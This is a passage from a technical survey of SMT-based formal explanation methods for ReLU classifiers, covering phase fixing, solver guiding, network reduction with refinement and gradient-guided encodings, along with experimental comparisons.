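(declare-const g1 Bool)
(declare-const g2 Bool)
(assert (=> g1 (> z1 0.0)))     ; prefer: first neuron active
(assert (=> g2 (<= z2 0.0)))    ; prefer: second neuron inactive
```

These lines can go after the constraints in the earlier SMT-LIB listing. Whenever the solver has to make a choice, it sets the next undecided g to true, and it returns to its usual rules when none are left. The new lines exclude no solutions, because g₁ and g₂ can also be false. Guiding therefore changes the search time but not the meaning of an "unsat" answer.

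The lines have no special effect in an ordinary solver, so its decision procedure has to be modified to try the g's first. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues implemented this in Z3 and OpenSMT, and report that it made computing explanations orders of magnitude faster. MathSAT5 already had a more limited version.

### Fixing neurons to a phase

Fixing a neuron removes one branch of its ReLU from the formula. For the same sample, the fixed formula is

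```
(assert (= a1 z1))              ; replaces (= a1 (relu z1))
(assert (= a2 0.0))             ; replaces (= a2 (relu z2))
```

The outputs become o₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ and o₂ = −(2x₁ + x₃), with no case splits left. But this is a different network, which puts inputs such as (1, 4, 0) in the wrong class. The explanation therefore has to include the conditions under which the fixed phases are correct:

2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 0.

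A theorem in the study shows that this is enough. Let φ_C be the phase conditions, and let φ′ be a formula that the sample satisfies and that guarantees class c in the fixed network. Then φ′ ∧ φ_C guarantees class c in the original network. The proof is short:

1. The sample satisfies φ′ by assumption and φ_C because its own phases define φ_C. At least one input therefore satisfies the explanation.
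2. Take any input in the domain that satisfies both formulas. Every fixed neuron of the original network is then in the phase that the fixed network assumes. Going through the layers in order, each neuron has the same value in both networks, so the outputs are equal too.
3. The fixed network predicts c for this input because of φ′. The original network has the same outputs, so it also predicts c.

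The published proof treats the original constraints with φ_C added as equivalent to the fixed constraints. This is slightly too strong, because (1, 4, 0) satisfies the fixed constraints but not φ_C. The theorem still holds, because it only requires that the original constraints and φ_C together imply the fixed ones.

In the example, 2x₁ + x₃ is never negative, so the fixed network predicts class 1 on the whole domain. The formula φ′ can therefore be "true", and the phase conditions alone are the explanation. They cover 83% of the domain, compared with 91% for all of class 1. The second neuron is active for almost all the inputs they miss.

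When every neuron is fixed, the explanation can cover only inputs that share the sample's entire phase pattern. On those inputs, each output is a known linear function of the features. The largest possible explanation is then φ_C together with o_c ≥ oⱼ for every other class j (apart from ties). One can write this down directly, so a solver is needed only when some neurons stay free.

The study suggests leaving a neuron free when its pre-activation at the sample is almost 0, for example within 0.001 of 0. If such a neuron were fixed, the explanation would end right next to the sample.

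### Leaving the relevant neurons free

The hybrid method fixes only neurons that seem irrelevant to the boundary between classes. It first looks for an adversarial example, a slightly changed version of the sample that the network puts in another class. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error while keeping it close to the sample. The method then fixes every neuron whose phase is the same for the sample and the adversarial example. It leaves the other neurons free and guides the solver's choices for them.

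For the sample (1, 1, 3), one adversarial example is (0, 2.25, 1.75), which belongs to class 2. The first neuron is active at both inputs, but the second is active only at the adversarial example. The hybrid method therefore fixes the first neuron and leaves the second free. The only phase condition is 2x₁ + x₃ > 0, so the explanation can now cover all of class 1 except the point (0, 0, 0).

The theorem holds for any choice of fixed neurons, so the explanation is still correct even if a badly chosen adversarial example makes it smaller or the query slower.

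### Experiments with up to fourteen layers

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues tested these methods with OpenSMT on 100 random samples from each of five datasets. The networks were fully connected, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Hidden layers | Limit per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 3,072 | 43 | 1–14 | 15 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 10 | 1–14 | 10 minutes |
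| Digits (MNIST) | 784 | 10 | 1–14 | 10 minutes |
| Obesity | 15 | 7 | 1–8 | 5 minutes |
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 2 | 1–8 | 5 minutes |

The direct encoding never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. Guiding every neuron did much better, although the formula still contained the whole network. Most of the direct encoding's difficulty therefore seems to come from the order in which the solver chooses phases.

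Fixing every neuron's phase was the fastest method on the medical data and the traffic signs, but it timed out on deeper networks for the digits and photographs. Searching over phases can't be the cause, because the only choice left in these formulas is which other class wins. The study attributes the timeouts to OpenSMT's simplex procedure, which came close to its worst-case behavior on such tightly constrained formulas. The hybrid method avoided this problem and was usually the fastest or second fastest.

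The choice of interpolation algorithm made little difference to the speed, except that the algorithm with the weakest formulas slowed the hybrid method down by producing many non-convex constraints. The algorithm with the strongest formulas was the fastest, but its explanations usually covered nothing beyond the sample. The remaining comparisons use the algorithm with the second-strongest formulas.

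VeriX, which frees pixels one at a time, was much slower than the new methods on the images. It was faster than all of them only on the heart-attack data, and only slightly. The tests ran VeriX with changes to free features limited to 0.5%, limited to 5%, and unlimited. The unlimited setting is the fairest comparison because the new explanations also cover the whole domain. Two stronger competitors are missing: VeriX+, which did not run successfully on most of the networks, and the abstraction method described below, which the study leaves to future work.

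With 200 neurons per layer, many more runs timed out. Fixing every neuron still scaled well on the traffic signs. VeriX failed on most of the image networks but did well on the medical ones.

Fixing phases might be expected to give narrower explanations, so the study checked which explanations contained which others on heart-attack networks with one to four layers:

- The direct and guided explanations were equivalent in 98% of cases.
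- The explanation with every neuron fixed contained the guided one in 100% of cases and the hybrid one in 98%.
- The hybrid explanation contained the guided one in 95% of cases.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues suggest that the region with the sample's phases is still large, and that its simpler, convex constraints make it easier for interpolation to generalize. However, the interpolation algorithm used here stays close to the sample, so its explanations are easily contained in others. With weaker algorithms, the explanations often overlapped without either containing the other. For three images of digits, the study also measured how far each pixel could be darkened without losing the guarantee. Fixing every neuron allowed more darkening than guiding, and both allowed much more than VeriX.

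The new explanations can reach tens or hundreds of megabytes, whereas VeriX's take up a few kilobytes. Even the formula for a whole digit network with fourteen layers of 50 neurons is only 2.5 megabytes. That network's phase conditions alone, written in terms of the pixels, are 700 inequalities with up to 784 coefficients each. A program can still use such a formula, and computing the darkened images took only a few seconds.

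### An invariant for every layer

The study also tried fixing phases without interpolation. This variant treats the network as a process whose state is the list of activations in the current layer, and each step computes the next layer. It searches for an inductive invariant, a statement Inv about the activations and the layer number that meets three conditions:

1. Inv is true of the input.
2. If Inv is true of one layer, it is true of the next.
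3. If Inv is true of the output layer, the network predicts class c.

The search program fills in templates such as "in layer 3, activation 7 is at most 2.5" and keeps the statements that pass the first two checks. If these statements together also pass the third, they form the explanation. Fixing the phases makes each step linear, so the second check no longer involves case splits. The result applies to other inputs of the original network only if they satisfy the phase conditions.

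On the medical networks, the search mostly timed out with the direct encoding but solved many of the same problems when the phases were fixed. It timed out on all the image networks because it is sensitive to the number of features. The study presents the search only as a proof of concept.

### Merging neurons and refining the result

An encoding can also replace some neurons with ranges of possible values, whereas the methods above either keep a neuron's exact behavior or restrict the inputs. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) does this for neurons that behave alike on the inputs under study, such as the many sigmoid neurons whose output is close to 0 or 1 for a particular image. The method removes these neurons and adds their possible contributions to the next layer's biases, which become intervals. The smaller network then outputs sets that always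 contain the original network's outputs.

In the three-input network, suppose x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2. Then a₁ ≥ 4 and a₂ lies in [0, 1]. Replacing the second neuron with this interval gives o₁ ≥ 4 − 4 = 0 and o₂ ≤ −4 + 4 = 0, which proves class 1. The condition 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16 also guarantees class 1, but replacing the neuron with an interval can't prove it. The bounds are then a₁ ≥ 3.2 and a₂ ≤ 4/3, so the lower bound on o₁ is about −2.1. The proof fails because the replacement omits the constraint that a₁ and a₂ can't take these extreme values together.

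Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, build an explanation method on this reduction. They prove that if a set of fixed features guarantees the class in the reduced network, it also does so in the original. A minimal set for the reduced network may contain features that the original doesn't need, so they refine the network as they go:

1. Start with a network reduced to 10% of its neurons, and try to free one feature.
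2. If the reduced network proves the class, leave the feature free.
3. Otherwise, run the counterexample through the original network. If the class really changes, keep the feature fixed.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, restore another 10% of the neurons and try again, up to the full network.

The method tests features in the same order as the standard deletion algorithm, so both end with the same explanation. Bassan and colleagues compared them on three image classifiers, two of them with sigmoid neurons, using the verifier CORA. The explanations cover only changes to the free pixels of at most 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for the photographs. The last two columns show the average number of pixels still fixed when a time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds ended the search.

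| Images | Time, full network | Time, with refinement | Pixels, full network | Pixels, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 |
| Small photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 |

Using a single reduced network throughout was less effective. On the digits, a network with 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels fixed, and one with 90% left 373. The best single size, 50%, left 286. The solver finishes quickly on small networks but can't free enough pixels, and it runs out of time on large ones.

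A search that stops early still gives a correct explanation, though not a minimal one. Even when the search finishes, the proof of minimality depends on the verifier being able to answer every query about the full network, which may not be possible with sigmoid neurons.

Boumazouza and colleagues accept a similar trade-off in FAME. They compute explanations from an over-approximation of the network, so the explanations are correct for the real network but may include unnecessary features.

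*MUC-G4* (2025) keeps every neuron in the SMT formula but replaces some ReLU constraints with linear relaxations. An unsat core of the relaxed formula also holds for the exact one. To stay complete, it then restores the exact constraints for the neurons that the relaxation probably overestimates most.

### Encoding only part of the first layer

An earlier method leaves out nearly all of the network. In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction when all other pixels are set to 0. They first encoded a complete digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Z3 solved the problem for only 41 of 100 images according to the main text, or 34 according to the appendix, which gives a time limit of 60 minutes.

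They then used integrated gradients to choose which neurons to encode. This technique gradually increases the first-layer activations from 0 to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one on the predicted class. The formula contains only the k neurons with the highest scores. Each pixel i has a variable mᵢ, which is 1 if the pixel stays and 0 if it is masked, and each chosen neuron t must satisfy

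Σᵢ wₜᵢ mᵢ xᵢ + bₜ > γ · aₜ,

where the xᵢ are the original pixel values, aₜ is the neuron's original activation and γ is a chosen fraction. Z3 minimizes the number of pixels that stay. The constraints are linear and involve no ReLU case splits, although the solver still has to choose which pixels to keep.

This made the method practical for Inception-v1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Sahoo and colleagues used 3,304 images of 224 × 224 pixels, with k = 3,000 and γ = 0, and gave each block of 4 × 4 pixels a single variable. The solver kept about 17% of the image on average, whereas the pixels connected to at least one chosen neuron made up 43%.

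The solver proves only that the chosen neurons stay active. The formula contains neither the later layers nor the classes, so the network may classify the masked image differently. Sahoo and colleagues left the class out partly because heavily masked images look unlike the training data and the network's predictions for them are unreliable. Even their complete encoding gave a weaker guarantee than an abductive explanation, since it covered only the case where the missing pixels are black, not every value they could take.
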